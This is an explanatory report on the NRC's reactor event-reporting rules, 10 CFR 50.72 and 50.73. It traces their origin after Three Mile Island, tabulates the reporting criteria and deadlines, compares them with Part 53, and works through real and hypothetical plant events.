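# NRC reportable-event rules: how reactor event reports lead to inspection, enforcement and license action, and what could carry over to frontier AI licensing

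## Reactor licenses and why the NRC requires event reports

A company that runs a nuclear power reactor in the United States must report certain problems at the plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian reactors. Two regulations in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) require this. Under 10 CFR 50.72, the company telephones the NRC within hours of the event. Under 10 CFR 50.73, it sends a written report within 60 days of discovering the event. A report can lead to anything from very little to, in principle, the loss of the license.

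Nuclear energy was a military business until the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened it to commercial use. For the next two decades, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the new industry. Congress came to see this dual role as a problem, and in 1974 it split the two jobs and gave safety to the new NRC (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, 2026). An NRC operating license permits a named company, the licensee, to run a particular reactor under certain conditions, and the licensee is answerable for the plant. The NRC cut back its inspections in March 2026, but licensees are still responsible for safety and must still correct every breach of the requirements, according to the agency's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

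The technical specifications are the part of the license that matters most from day to day. They set operating limits, such as those on the pressure and radioactivity of the cooling water, and list the safety equipment that must be in working order while the reactor runs. They also limit how long the plant may keep running when listed equipment is out of service. For example, if a standby pump needs a new bearing, the technical specifications might allow 72 hours for the repair. If the repair isn't finished by then, the licensee must start shutting down the reactor.

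The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant, with much the same access to the site as the licensee's own staff. They walk through the plant, read control-room logs, watch tests and repairs, and ask about anything that looks odd, but they do not operate anything. Much of their time goes to baseline inspections, the planned checks that every plant gets under the Reactor Oversight Process, the NRC's standing program for inspecting and grading operating reactors. The NRC (2026) estimates that it is cutting baseline inspection hours by 38 percent, while keeping the two residents. It eliminated five of the residents' inspection procedures, moving their risk-significant parts into others, and kept eight, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's account of the changes.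 With fewer inspection hours, the NRC will presumably depend more on what licensees tell it.

### What the reports are about

A power reactor splits uranium atoms to heat water and make steam, which turns a turbine. The uranium fuel is packed into thin metal tubes that sit in a steel vessel full of water. The fuel as a whole is called the core. Three barriers stand between its radioactive material and the people outside: the metal tubes (the cladding), the vessel with its connected piping, and the containment, a thick concrete and steel structure around both.

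A reactor keeps producing heat after it is shut down. When an operator pushes a button or instruments detect a reading outside its limits, control rods slide into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. Engineers call this rapid shutdown a scram, or a reactor trip. But the fragments of atoms that have already split go on decaying, and just after a scram they still give off 6 or 7 percent of the reactor's full heat. For a plant that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is about 200 megawatts, falling to perhaps 15 a day later. If the water that carries this heat away drains off and nothing replaces it, the fuel overheats, its cladding fails and eventually the fuel melts. This is called core damage, and most of the plant's safety equipment is there to prevent it or to contain what comes out if it happens.

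The NRC's *Licensee Event Report System* (1983), the notice that created today's written report, lists four safety functions. The plant must always be able to shut the reactor down and keep it safely shut down, remove the leftover heat, control the release of radioactive material, and limit the consequences of an accident. Control rods handle shutdown, and cooling pumps and heat exchangers remove the heat. Valves that seal the containment and filters on the air leaving it control radioactive releases and also limit the consequences of an accident. Emergency core cooling, a set of pumps and tanks that force water into the vessel when a pipe breaks or a valve sticks open, mainly serves to limit those consequences. Many of the pumps run on electricity, which normally comes from the plant's own generator or the grid. When that supply fails, emergency diesel generators start within seconds.

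Plants have at least two sets of most of this equipment. Each independent set of pumps, valves and power supply is called a train, and one train can normally perform the safety function alone. The second train provides a backup as long as the two don't fail for the same reason. The NRC's notice gives the example of a pump that breaks down because of improper lubrication. If the pump in the other train had the same bad lubrication, and engineers would reasonably expect it to fail too, the plant could have lost the whole safety function. The licensee must then report the event, even if the second pump never stopped. If the second pump was sound, the licensee may not have to report the first pump's failure under this criterion.

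A few systems have only one train. The notice's example is high-pressure coolant injection in reactors that boil water directly in the vessel. Losing it is reportable even when the technical specifications allow the plant to run without it for a limited time, so a licensee can be in compliance with its license and still have to report the loss to the NRC.

### Three Mile Island and the telephone rule

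At around 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency core cooling, and about half the core melted. The NRC's regional office did not learn of the accident until about 7:45. Communication remained poor, and two days later staff at NRC headquarters mistook a radiation reading taken directly above the plant for an off-site reading and recommended an evacuation.

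The NRC's *Notification of Significant Events* (1980) describes the agency's first remedy, a dedicated telephone line in every control room that rang at the NRC Operations Center as soon as someone at the plant picked up the receiver. The agency also sent bulletins and letters asking licensees to call within one hour whenever a reactor was not in a "controlled or expected condition." These requests had no legal force, and in several cases licensees did not call promptly. On February 29, 1980, the NRC therefore made the calls mandatory by issuing the first version of 50.72. It skipped the usual public comment beforehand, saying it needed the information at once.

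That rule listed twelve kinds of event that licensees had to report by phone within an hour. Some were plainly grave, such as exceeding a safety limit, sabotage, or anything that triggered the plant's emergency plan. Others seem less serious today, such as a strike by the security guards. For four of the twelve, the licensee also had to keep the line open until the NRC agreed to close it. The NRC gave two reasons for wanting to know about events quickly. It had to be able to act in time to protect people, and it had to be able to tell the public how serious the threat was, because it believed it had a duty to relieve public fear.

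In the NRC's authorization act for fiscal year 1980, Congress then required every commercial reactor license to include a condition that the licensee notify the NRC immediately of any accident that could release fission products (the radioactive fragments of split atoms) above the limits for normal operation. A breach "may, in the Commission's discretion, constitute grounds for license revocation." The text appears in the rulemaking notice that DeYoung (1983), the head of the NRC's inspection and enforcement office, sent to Congress when the agency carried out the instruction. A few commenters objected that the NRC did not need a license condition because it could already enforce its own regulations. The NRC did not really dispute this, but answered that Congress had asked for the condition.

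By then the agency had worked under the 1980 rule for three years and was getting calls it could not use. Licensees had to telephone when a worker went to hospital with chest pains unrelated to radiation, or when a security computer failed for a few minutes. Callers often could not say which requirement they were calling under, so the duty officer had to guess how seriously the plant took the matter.

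The 1983 revision cut such reports and sorted the remaining ones by urgency. Declared emergencies and the more serious other events kept the one-hour deadline. The notice from DeYoung explains that the NRC did not set a shorter deadline because it did not want to interfere with operators in the first critical minutes of an accident. Less urgent events had to be reported within four hours, short enough that the people on shift at the time would probably make the call themselves, while they remembered what had happened. Scrams moved to the four-hour group. Several commenters called scrams "non-events" and wanted the requirement relaxed further, but the NRC replied that information about them had helped it find safety problems.

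### The written report

A call made within the hour can alert the NRC, but it will rarely explain why something happened, and Three Mile Island had shown the danger of not finding out. Eighteen months before that accident, the same kind of valve that stuck open there had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The Davis-Besse operators also cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was at low power and the core was not damaged. No clear warning reached the control room at Three Mile Island. After the accident, Longstreth and colleagues note, the NRC set up an office to collect and review operating data from all plants. The NRC also describes an item in its action plan on coordinating how licensees, the industry and the agency evaluated operating experience.

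Plants already filed written reports, called licensee event reports (LERs), but each plant's technical specifications had their own definition of a "reportable occurrence," which made it hard to compare plants. The July 1983 rule, now 50.73, replaced these definitions with a single set of criteria. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements of 10 CFR Part 50, Sections 50.72 and 50.73* (1983), a circular letter sent to licensees that December, listed the changes to make in their technical specifications and offered model wording. Both 1983 rules took effect on January 1, 1984.

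The NRC wanted to learn from experience, so it sought enough detail in licensee event reports (LERs) to support engineering studies, spot trends across the industry, and identify accident precursors, which are smaller events that might have led to a serious accident if something else had gone wrong. An LER therefore describes the event and the planned corrective action clearly enough for a reader who knows reactors, but not that particular one, to follow. The original deadline was 30 days from discovery, and amendments in 2000 extended it to 60.

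The industry objected mainly to the workload. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities had set up after Three Mile Island, counted the scrams in a one-month period and estimated that the draft rule would cover about 55 a month. At 100 hours per report, the 660 extra reports a year would take about 32 person-years of work. The NRC thought 100 hours was much too high, because licensees already had to investigate their scrams internally. It also wanted safety equipment to work when needed and not to be needed often, so a scram report was useful even if every component had performed perfectly.

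Still, the complaint about workload had some basis. In a 1981 survey that Longstreth and colleagues cite, plant operators said that the stream of new orders and technical requirements, along with extensive reporting obligations, distracted them from running their plants safely. The NRC also made one large concession. It had planned to make a voluntary industry database on equipment reliability compulsory and merge it with the LERs. When INPO offered in 1981 to manage and fund the database, the NRC dropped the plan and limited its own rule to significant events, but warned that it might return to rulemaking if the utilities did not take part.

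The two rules then had only minor changes until the NRC amended them in 2000 (NRC, 2000). In September 2026, the NRC proposed revising them again to update the reporting of nonemergency events, which a licensee must report even though it has not declared an emergency (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026).

### From an event to the license

Several separate decisions lie between an event at a plant and any change to its license, and none of them compels the next. The licensee first judges whether the event meets the reporting criteria. If it does, the licensee telephones the NRC, then investigates and sends a written report, though some events require only the call or only the report. NRC staff decide whether the event warrants an inspection beyond the routine ones. If inspectors conclude that the licensee fell short, the agency grades the shortcoming as a finding according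 to its effect on risk, treats it as a violation of a requirement, or does both. The agency also decides whether to impose a penalty and whether to issue an order, a legally binding instruction that can modify, suspend or revoke the license. If the equipment worked as designed during a scram and the licensee reported it on time, the licensee may have broken no rule, and the matter can end with the written report.

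## Telephone reports due within one, four or eight hours

A licensee must telephone the NRC about any emergency it declares and about eleven kinds of non-emergency event. The deadlines in 10 CFR 50.72 range from one to eight hours, and the licensee must determine which applies. Calls go to the NRC Operations Center over the Emergency Notification System, the successor to the dedicated lines of 1980. If that system is down, the licensee must use an ordinary telephone or another method that will get the report through, according to the rule's text in the government's online CFR (eCFR, *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*).

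### Declared emergencies

Each plant's emergency plan has four emergency classes, and the licensee declares one when plant conditions match those in the plan. An unusual event, the lowest class, involves a possible loss of some of the plant's safety margin. An alert involves an actual or potential substantial loss of that margin. In a site area emergency, equipment that protects the public has failed or probably will. In a general emergency, serious core damage has begun or is close, and the containment may fail.

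The licensee first notifies state and local agencies, which decide whether people nearby should evacuate or stay indoors. It must notify the NRC immediately afterwards, and no later than one hour after declaring the emergency. The hour starts at the declaration, not the first alarm, so a licensee that was slow to declare could call late without missing this deadline. Appendix E to Part 50 largely addresses this by requiring licensees to be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the signs that call for one.

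For an alert or higher emergency, the licensee must also switch on the Emergency Response Data System within an hour. The system sends readings from the plant's computers to the NRC, so agency staff do not have to get every number from someone in a busy control room.

The caller has to name the emergency class or, for a nonemergency event, the paragraph of the rule that sets the deadline. The duty officer no longer has to guess, as duty officers did in the early 1980s.

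### The eleven nonemergency events

A licensee that has not declared an emergency checks the event against the criteria below. Every call is due "as soon as practical" and no later than the one-, four- or eight-hour limit.

| Paragraph of 50.72 | What the licensee must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| (b)(1) | A departure from the technical specifications under 10 CFR 50.54(x) | 1 hour |
| (b)(2)(i) | The start of a shutdown that the technical specifications require | 4 hours |
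| (b)(2)(iv)(A) | Emergency core cooling water entering the reactor coolant system on a valid signal, or failing to enter when it should have | 4 hours |
| (b)(2)(iv)(B) | A scram while the reactor is critical, meaning that its chain reaction is sustaining itself | 4 hours |
| (b)(2)(xi) | A health, safety or environmental matter on which the licensee plans a news release or notifies another government agency | 4 hours |
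| (b)(3)(ii)(A) | Serious degradation of the plant, including its main safety barriers | 8 hours |
| (b)(3)(ii)(B) | An unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades safety | 8 hours |
| (b)(3)(iv)(A) | Valid actuation (starting up) of any safety system on a list in the rule | 8 hours |
| (b)(3)(v) | A condition that, at the time of discovery, could have prevented a safety function | 8 hours |
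| (b)(3)(xii) | Transport of a radioactively contaminated person to an off-site medical facility | 8 hours |
| (b)(3)(xiii) | A major loss of the ability to assess an emergency, respond off-site or communicate off-site | 8 hours |

Under 50.54(x), operators may deliberately depart from the license in an emergency when they must act at once to protect the public and can see no adequate way to do so within the license. A senior operator must approve the departure. The operators do not need the NRC's permission first, but the licensee must report the departure to the NRC within an hour.

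A required shutdown becomes reportable when it starts. If the 72 hours allowed for replacing a pump's bearing run out, for example, the licensee has four hours to call the NRC from when it begins lowering the reactor's power. The licensee must still call if the mechanics finish the repair when the reactor is at half power and the operators bring it back up.

The news-release criterion covers matters that may have little to do with the reactor. The rule's examples are a death on the site and an accidental release of contaminated materials. The criterion fits one of the reasons the NRC wanted prompt calls in 1980, which was to be able to answer a worried public.

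Loss of emergency capability includes losing a large part of the control room's instruments, the telephone link to the NRC, or the system for alerting people off-site. *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72(b)(3)(xiii)* (Lewin, 2014) is NRC guidance on this criterion alone.

All eleven criteria may soon change. In February 2026 the NRC stopped citing licensees for violations of five of them. *Enforcement Guidance Memorandum (EGM) 2025-002* (Pham, 2026) set this arrangement to last until November 23, 2026, or until a new rule removed the five. The NRC proposed the rule in September, as gHale reported, and Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives the rule a planned final date of March 31, 2027.

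### The terms that decide cases

A safety system's actuation is valid if it responds to real conditions in the plant, such as a falling water level, or if operators start the system deliberately by hand outside a planned test. If a technician bumps a relay and a pump starts, the actuation is invalid. On December 29, 2025, for example, the reactor at McGuire Unit 1 in North Carolina tripped automatically when a fault locked out the main generator. The operators started the auxiliary feedwater pumps by hand because they expected the automatic signal. NRC's *Event Notification Report for December 31, 2025* (2025) records that the licensee reported the trip and the valid actuation of the pumps in one call.

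Unlike the eight-hour criterion, the scram criterion does not contain the word "valid." The licensee must therefore call within four hours if a faulty sensor scrams a running reactor, but the eight-hour criterion would not apply if the same sensor started an emergency diesel generator. Planned tests are exempt in both cases.

"Seriously degraded" applies to the plant as a whole, including the barriers between the fuel and the outside world, but the defect can be small. Also on December 29, the licensee of LaSalle Unit 1 in Illinois concluded that water was leaking through the wall of a three-quarter-inch vent valve on the reactor's recirculation system. The reactor was already in cold shutdown, and the licensee planned to repair the leak before restarting. The licensee still reported a degraded condition because the valve formed part of the boundary that holds the reactor's cooling water.

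An unanalyzed condition is one outside the studies the licensee used to show that the plant is safe. It is reportable only if it also significantly degrades safety. Small pockets of gas in cooling pipes, which engineers have already studied and found harmless, do not qualify, but enough gas to hinder heat removal from the core would qualify.

The phrase "could have prevented the fulfillment of the safety function" probably takes the most judgment to apply. It can cover a problem even if no accident happened and nobody needed the equipment. A failed test, a wrong procedure or an error in a design calculation can be enough. But the failure of one component is exempt if redundant equipment in the same system was "operable and available" to do the job. The equipment must be both, so a second pump in perfect condition doesn't qualify if a mechanic has disconnected its power.

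This criterion also applies only if the condition could have prevented the safety function at the time of discovery. If engineers learn on Monday that both trains were out of service for an hour last month, and both work now, the licensee does not have to call under this paragraph. The matching criterion for the written report lacks the words "at the time of discovery," so the licensee may still have to submit one.

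Other past events can require a call if they are discovered within three years of occurring. For example, an engineer checking old design documents in December 2026 might find that the plant spent a week of 2025 in an unanalyzed condition that significantly degraded safety. The licensee would have to report it, but would not have to if that week had been in 2022.

### When the clock starts and who decides

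NRC's *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73*, a January 2013 manual known in the industry as NUREG-1022, explains how the agency's staff interpret the rule. It does not bind licensees, but the staff accept reports that follow it. They revised the previous edition because its ambiguities had left them unable to settle several disputes quickly.

The deadlines in 50.72 normally run from when the event occurs, or from discovery if the event is already over when someone finds it. NRC staff usually take discovery to be when a technician sees the problem, even if an engineer or supervisor reviews it only later. Otherwise a licensee could gain time by delaying that review.

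The time of discovery is harder to determine for a previously unrecognized condition, because the licensee may need an evaluation to learn whether it is reportable. The NRC staff want the evaluation to move at a pace that fits the possible danger. The licensee should report once it can no longer reasonably expect the equipment to work, or once significant doubts arise. This gives the licensee considerable discretion, because it judges for itself how serious its doubts are.

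An engineering judgment can be a documented analysis or simply the opinion of a technically qualified person, depending on how complicated and serious the matter is. The NRC does not require a written record, but its staff consider it prudent to note who made the judgment, when and on what basis. They expect the judgment to follow a logical line of thought whether or not it is written down. A note would presumably help a licensee that decided not to call and later had to explain that decision to an inspector.

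NRC staff hold that a licensee must call the Operations Center about a reportable event even if an NRC inspector was at the scene. The call is also required when the licensee has already discussed the event with the resident inspector or when an NRC inspector discovered it, though some licensees have believed otherwise.

A licensee must also report some information that the eleven criteria don't cover. Another regulation, 10 CFR 50.9, gives it two working days to tell the NRC's regional office about information it has identified as having significant implications for public health and safety, if no other rule already requires a report. A licensee might try to avoid this duty by never officially finding anything significant, but the NRC has said it can infer what a licensee thought from its actions, such as the effort it put into evaluating the problem. NRC staff also encourage licensees to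 report lesser matters voluntarily.

NRC staff say that reporting must not interfere with running the plant safely, so they allow some flexibility on timing, but they also tell licensees not to wait automatically until the deadline is near. In four calls between November 2025 and February 2026, licensees used between half and nearly nine-tenths of the time allowed. The call about LaSalle came just over four hours into an eight-hour limit, and the one about McGuire took 3 hours 31 minutes out of four. The call about River Bend, Louisiana, made under two eight-hour criteria, came after 6 hours 31 minutes, according to the times in NRC's *Event Notification Report for February 13, 2026* (2026). The call about Fermi Unit 2 in Michigan took 6 hours 24 minutes. All four met the deadline, and four calls are too few to show a habit of waiting.

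### Reporting while the event goes on

After the first call, the licensee must immediately report any worsening of conditions at the plant during the event, any change of emergency class and the end of the emergency. It must also tell the NRC the results of its assessments as they come in and whether its protective measures are working, and keep a line open continuously if the NRC asks for one.

The licensee must also report information about plant behavior "that is not understood." At Three Mile Island the operators had misread their instruments, so anyone who heard only their account would have shared the mistake. Reporting a puzzling reading lets NRC engineers start work on it before anyone at the plant has explained it. But operators who are confidently wrong do not know that there is anything to report. This may be one reason for the data link, which carries readings whether or not anyone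 finds them odd.

### A call from Fermi 2

The Fermi 2 case shows that a call can turn out to be unnecessary. At 9:57 a.m. on November 12, 2025, with the reactor at full power, operators took the high-pressure coolant injection system out of service for its quarterly test. This system pumps water into the reactor vessel during certain accidents. At 12:50 p.m. they tried to open the system's minimum flow valve, but it did not move. The valve keeps the pump from overheating by giving the water somewhere to go when little of it is reaching the reactor.

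High-pressure coolant injection has only one train, so the exception for redundant equipment in the same system could not apply. Reactor core isolation cooling, which can also supply water to the vessel, still worked, but it is a separate system. At 7:14 that evening the licensee called the NRC and reported a condition that could have prevented the plant from limiting the consequences of an accident. The operations officer who took the call noted, among other things, that off-site power was normal and all the emergency diesel generators were available. The officer's record also names the regional duty officer who was notified.

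The licensee called again on December 30, 48 days later, to retract the report. Its analysis had found that the injection system could have performed its safety function even with the valve stuck closed, so the licensee said that neither the telephone report nor a written one was required. The written report would have been due twelve days later.

The NRC staff expect a licensee to give sound, logical reasons for a retraction. If the first report was based on a judgment that equipment could not work, the licensee should explain why it changed that judgment and how the change affects the reporting criterion. In the public record, the Fermi licensee gives its conclusion about the valve but not the calculation behind it, so an outsider can't check the result. Still, the option to retract should make licensees more willing to call while they are unsure, because correcting a mistaken report takes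 little more than a second call.

The NRC keeps a retracted report in its database along with the retraction. The Fermi entry ran again in the public list of December 31 under a banner announcing the retraction. The NRC publishes such a list roughly every working day, as the index in its *Event Notification Reports for 2025* (2025) shows. The lists show which plant called, at what time, under which paragraph and what the licensee said.

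The entries can also be used to estimate roughly how many calls the NRC gets. The Fermi report of November 12 is number 58036, and the River Bend report of February 4 is number 58148. If the NRC numbers its notifications in sequence, it received 112 in 84 days, or just under 500 a year. Only some of these concern reactors, because the series also covers hospitals, fuel factories and other users of radioactive material.

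### Plants licensed under Part 53

Every commercial power reactor now running in the United States is a light-water reactor, cooled by ordinary water. Some companies want to build reactors that use molten salt, gas or liquid metal instead. Part 53, a set of licensing rules meant to suit any design, took effect on April 29, 2026. Its telephone rule, 10 CFR 53.1630, appears in full in eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants*. Plants licensed under the older Parts 50 and 52 still follow 50.72.

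| Event in 50.72 | Treatment in 53.1630 |
|---|---|
| Emergency departure from technical specifications (1 hour) | Kept |
| Start of a required shutdown (4 hours) | Kept |
| Emergency core cooling discharge (4 hours) | Absent |
| Scram of a critical reactor (4 hours) | Kept |
| News release or notice to another agency (4 hours) | Absent |
| No equivalent | New: unplanned movement, change of state or chemical interaction of a significant amount of radioactive material (4 hours) |
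| Serious degradation (8 hours) | Kept |
| Unanalyzed condition (8 hours) | Kept, but tied to the safety analysis that 53.450 requires |
| Valid actuation of a listed system (8 hours) | Absent |
| Possible loss of a safety function (8 hours) | Absent |
| Transport of a contaminated person (8 hours) | Absent |
| Major loss of emergency capability (8 hours) | Kept |

The new rule lists no light-water systems, while the old one lists eight groups of equipment, most of it specific to one type of water-cooled reactor. One entry covers the hydroelectric units that supply emergency power at a single plant, Oconee in South Carolina. A few terms in 53.1630, such as "reactor protection system" and "control room indication," still reflect a fairly conventional plant, but they could apply to most designs.

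Avoiding light-water terms explains only some of the omissions, however. Of the five missing criteria, only those on core cooling discharge and listed systems name light-water equipment. A molten-salt reactor also has to shut down and remove leftover heat, so the NRC could have kept the safety-function criterion almost word for word. The five are the same ones that Pham told inspectors to stop citing at existing plants, on the ground that such reports lacked a clear link to safety or a demonstrable public benefit. The NRC probably left them out of Part 53 for much the same reason.

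If a test showed that a Part 53 plant's only emergency cooling system could not run, the licensee would not have to call the NRC for that reason alone. It would have to call if the failure seriously degraded the plant, put it in an unanalyzed condition that significantly degraded safety, or forced a shutdown under the technical specifications.

The one new criterion seems to have been written for other kinds of reactor. In some molten-salt designs the fuel is dissolved in the coolant, so radioactive material could leak into the wrong tank or freeze in a pipe without any cladding failing. Liquid sodium, another coolant, burns in air and reacts violently with water. But 53.1630 gives no figure for a "significant amount" of material, and NUREG-1022 covers only the older rules, so the first licensees to use the criterion will have to rely heavily on their own engineering judgment.

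The procedure is also somewhat looser. For four-hour and eight-hour reports, a Part 53 licensee may use a method other than the Emergency Notification System if the report arrives on time and the licensee confirms that the NRC received it. The licensee's emergency plan specifies how to activate the data links, and 53.1630 sets no one-hour limit for doing so. During an event, the licensee must report only "important" information about plant behavior that it does not understand. The older rule does not include the word "important", and it can be hard to tell whether a reading is important before anyone understands it.

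## The written report due within 60 days

Licensees must often follow a phone call to the NRC with a written report, and they must also report in writing many events that never required a call. Under 10 CFR 50.73, the NRC requires a licensee event report (LER) whether the reactor was running or shut down, and however minor the part that started the event. Unless a criterion says otherwise, the rule covers events from the previous three years. Most licensees that commented on the 2000 amendments wanted two years, but the agency kept three because it tracks plants' performance indicators over that period, according to NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000).

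The table gives the criteria as they stood in July 2026, beside the telephone calls that cover the same ground.

| Paragraph of 50.73(a)(2) | What the licensee must report in writing | Matching call under 50.72 |
|---|---|---|
| (i)(A) | Completion of a shutdown that the technical specifications require | 4 hours, from the start of the shutdown |
| (i)(B) | Operation or a condition that the technical specifications prohibited | None |
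| (i)(C) | A departure from the technical specifications under 50.54(x) | 1 hour |
| (ii) | Serious degradation of the plant, or an unanalyzed condition that significantly degraded safety | 8 hours |
| (iii) | A natural or other external threat to the plant | None |
| (iv) | Actuation of a listed safety system | 4 hours for a scram of a critical reactor or a discharge of emergency core cooling water, 8 hours for most other valid actuations |
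| (v) | A condition that could have prevented a safety function | 8 hours, if it still could at the time of discovery |
| (vii) | One cause that made a train inoperable in each of several systems, or two trains in one system | None |
| (viii) | A radioactive release above 20 times the listed limits | None |
| (ix) | One cause that could have kept trains in different systems from performing a safety function | None |
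| (x) | An internal threat, such as a fire or toxic gas | None |

"None" means only that 50.72 has no matching nonemergency criterion. The licensee may still have to call the NRC for another reason, such as a declared emergency. Some calls need no LER, because the written-report rule has no criterion for news releases, taking a contaminated person to hospital or losing emergency communications.

### Breaches of the technical specifications

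Suppose the technical specifications allow a pump to be out of service for 72 hours, and an audit shows that last winter it was out for ten days while the plant kept running. The pump works now, so the NRC has no immediate action to take and does not require a phone call. The licensee must still explain in an LER how the plant came to run in a condition that its license prohibited.

The most useful exception to this criterion covers late tests. The technical specifications set how often the licensee must test its safety equipment. If the licensee forgets a pump test due in March but runs it in April, and the pump passes, it does not have to report the missed date, because the pump could evidently have done its job. If the pump fails, the exception does not apply, and the licensee has to work out how long the pump had been broken.

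Breaches of purely administrative specifications are also exempt. A breach of a limit is exempt too if the NRC had relaxed that limit before anyone noticed the breach, since the same operation would now be allowed.

The shutdown criterion requires an LER only if the plant completes the required shutdown. If the operators stop the shutdown partway, the licensee must still call the NRC.

The criterion for degraded and unanalyzed conditions uses nearly the same words in both rules. *Event Report Guidelines* (LaFlamme, 2024), an NRC guidance supplement, covers only this criterion.

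### Threats, releases and false starts

A licensee must report a storm, flood, fire or toxic gas release in writing if it posed an actual threat to the plant's safety or significantly hampered staff in work needed to run the plant safely. A hurricane that was forecast but turned out to sea would not normally count. The NRC removed these events from the telephone rule in 2000 because it expected a licensee facing such a threat to declare an emergency, which already requires a call within an hour.

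It gave a similar reason for dropping large radioactive releases from the telephone rule. For the written report, the licensee averages the concentration over one hour and compares it with the limits in Appendix B to Part 20, the NRC's radiation protection rules. An airborne release must be reported if the concentration anywhere outside the area the licensee controls exceeds 20 times the limit. For a liquid release, the licensee applies the same test where the liquid enters a river, lake or sea, leaving out dissolved noble gases and tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen.

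Breathing air at 20 times the limit for an hour would do a bystander little harm. The NRC set the limits so that a person breathing air at the limit for a year would receive roughly 50 millirem. An hour at 20 times the limit would give about a tenth of a millirem, less than an average American gets from natural sources in a day. The criterion is probably more useful as a sign that the plant has lost control of some of its radioactive material than as a measure of harm.

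For safety-system actuations, the written rule covers many false signals that the telephone rule leaves out. If a false signal starts a diesel generator, the licensee has to report the start within 60 days, but may do so by telephone instead of writing an LER. A false signal that scrams a critical reactor always requires an LER.

The rule exempts actuations that were part of a planned test or operation. It also exempts actuations caused by a false signal if the licensee had properly taken the system out of service or the system had already done its job, such as when a second scram signal arrives after all the control rods are in.

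### One cause, several trains

An LER is due when a single cause makes two trains of one safety system inoperable, meaning that neither can be relied on to do what the technical specifications require. It is also due when a single cause makes at least one train inoperable in each of several safety systems. For example, a bad batch of grease could stop both a cooling pump and a containment spray pump, which belong to different systems.

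Paragraph (ix) covers cases that do not meet this test. Suppose a manufacturing flaw jams a valve in one safety system, and engineers find the same flaw in another system's valve, which still opens. Only one train is inoperable, so paragraph (vii) does not apply, but the licensee may still have to report the flaw because it could have disabled a train in each system. The rule excludes normal wear and shared dependencies that are an expected result of the approved design, such as two pumps that draw power from the same supply.

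### Twenty days without a diesel generator

A hypothetical plant has two emergency diesel generators, A and B. Each can power one train of safety equipment if the grid fails, and the technical specifications allow one to be out of service for 72 hours. On June 1 a technician working on generator A's starting circuit leaves a wire disconnected. On June 9 mechanics take generator B out of service for six hours of planned maintenance, believing that A would start if needed. On June 21 operators test A and it does not start. Engineers find the disconnected wire, and the maintenance records show when the technician disconnected it.

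Without those records, the licensee would know only that A had failed on June 21 and would have no firm ground for saying that the failure began earlier. From the records, it knows that A could not have started for 20 days, which is far longer than 72 hours plus the time that the technical specifications allow for an orderly shutdown. The plant was operating in a prohibited condition, although nobody there knew it, so the licensee must send an LER.

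The six hours on June 9 matter more for safety, because if the grid had failed then, neither generator could have supplied power and the plant might have lost the ability to remove leftover heat. The licensee must also report this as a condition that could have prevented a safety function. The exemption for a single failed component does not apply, because the redundant generator was also unavailable. The condition is reportable even though the grid stayed up, because the NRC applies the criterion system by system. It said so in 2000, when commenters argued that a lost system should not count if other equipment could do the same job.

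Generator B was ready to run for the rest of the 20 days. The NRC does not expect a licensee applying this criterion to assume a further random failure, such as B breaking down too. If the mechanics had not worked on B, the licensee would have had to report only the breach of the technical specifications.

The licensee does not have to call the NRC about the lost safety function, because the telephone criterion applies to conditions at the time of discovery and generator B was back in service by June 21. If someone had spotted the disconnected wire during the six hours on June 9 when both generators were out, the licensee would have had eight hours to call.

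The criterion for one cause disabling two trains does not apply, because the disconnected wire disabled A and planned maintenance took B out of service. It would have applied if the technician had left the same wire disconnected on both. Pumps in several systems relied on A for backup power, but the plant's designers intended that dependency, so paragraph (ix) excludes it. The operators' attempt to start A was not a reportable actuation either, because it was part of a planned test.

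The criterion for unanalyzed conditions would be harder to apply. The licensee would have to judge whether six hours without either generator put the plant in a condition that its safety analyses did not cover and that significantly degraded safety. It might well conclude that the criterion was not met, since technical specifications commonly include required actions for when both generators are out. If it concluded that the criterion was met, it would have to call the NRC within eight hours as well as submit the written report.

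The LER is due by August 20, 60 days after the failed test, even if the engineers took another week to trace the wire. One report can cover both criteria.

### What the report must contain

The licensee writes the LER on NRC Form 366. The report begins with a short abstract of what happened, which failures contributed and what the licensee has done or plans to do about them. An engineer at another plant can read the abstract in a minute and decide whether to read the rest.

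The narrative starts with the plant's operating conditions and any equipment already out of service that contributed to the event. In the diesel case, this includes the maintenance on generator B. An engineer at another plant might conclude that the overlap with this maintenance was the real danger, and have operators test one generator before mechanics take the other apart.

Dates and approximate times show how long a fault stayed hidden. The licensee must say how it discovered each failure, so that others can check whether their own tests would have caught it sooner. If the failure disabled a train, the licensee estimates in the LER how long the train was out of service after discovery. For an event such as a scram, the LER describes which safety systems responded, automatically or manually, and readers can compare this with what they would expect at their own plant.

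The rule requires the report to give the cause of each failure separately from its mode, mechanism and effect. Generator A's failure mode was that it did not start, the mechanism was an open circuit, and the effect was the loss of emergency power to one train. The cause was the work on June 1, which a plant with a different make of generator could repeat. The LER must also give the manufacturer and model number of each failed component. These would matter more if a faulty relay had caused the failure, because other plants could then check whether they had the same relay. When the failed component has several functions, the licensee lists the other systems or functions that the failure affected, since these are easy to overlook.

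If human performance was a root cause, the licensee must discuss why the error happened and under what circumstances. Other plants can do little with "technician error", but if they learn that the procedure did not call for a test start after the work, they can check their own procedures for the same gap. Before the 2000 amendments, the rule was more specific and required the licensee to say, among other things, whether each personnel error was cognitive, meaning a mistake in understanding the situation.

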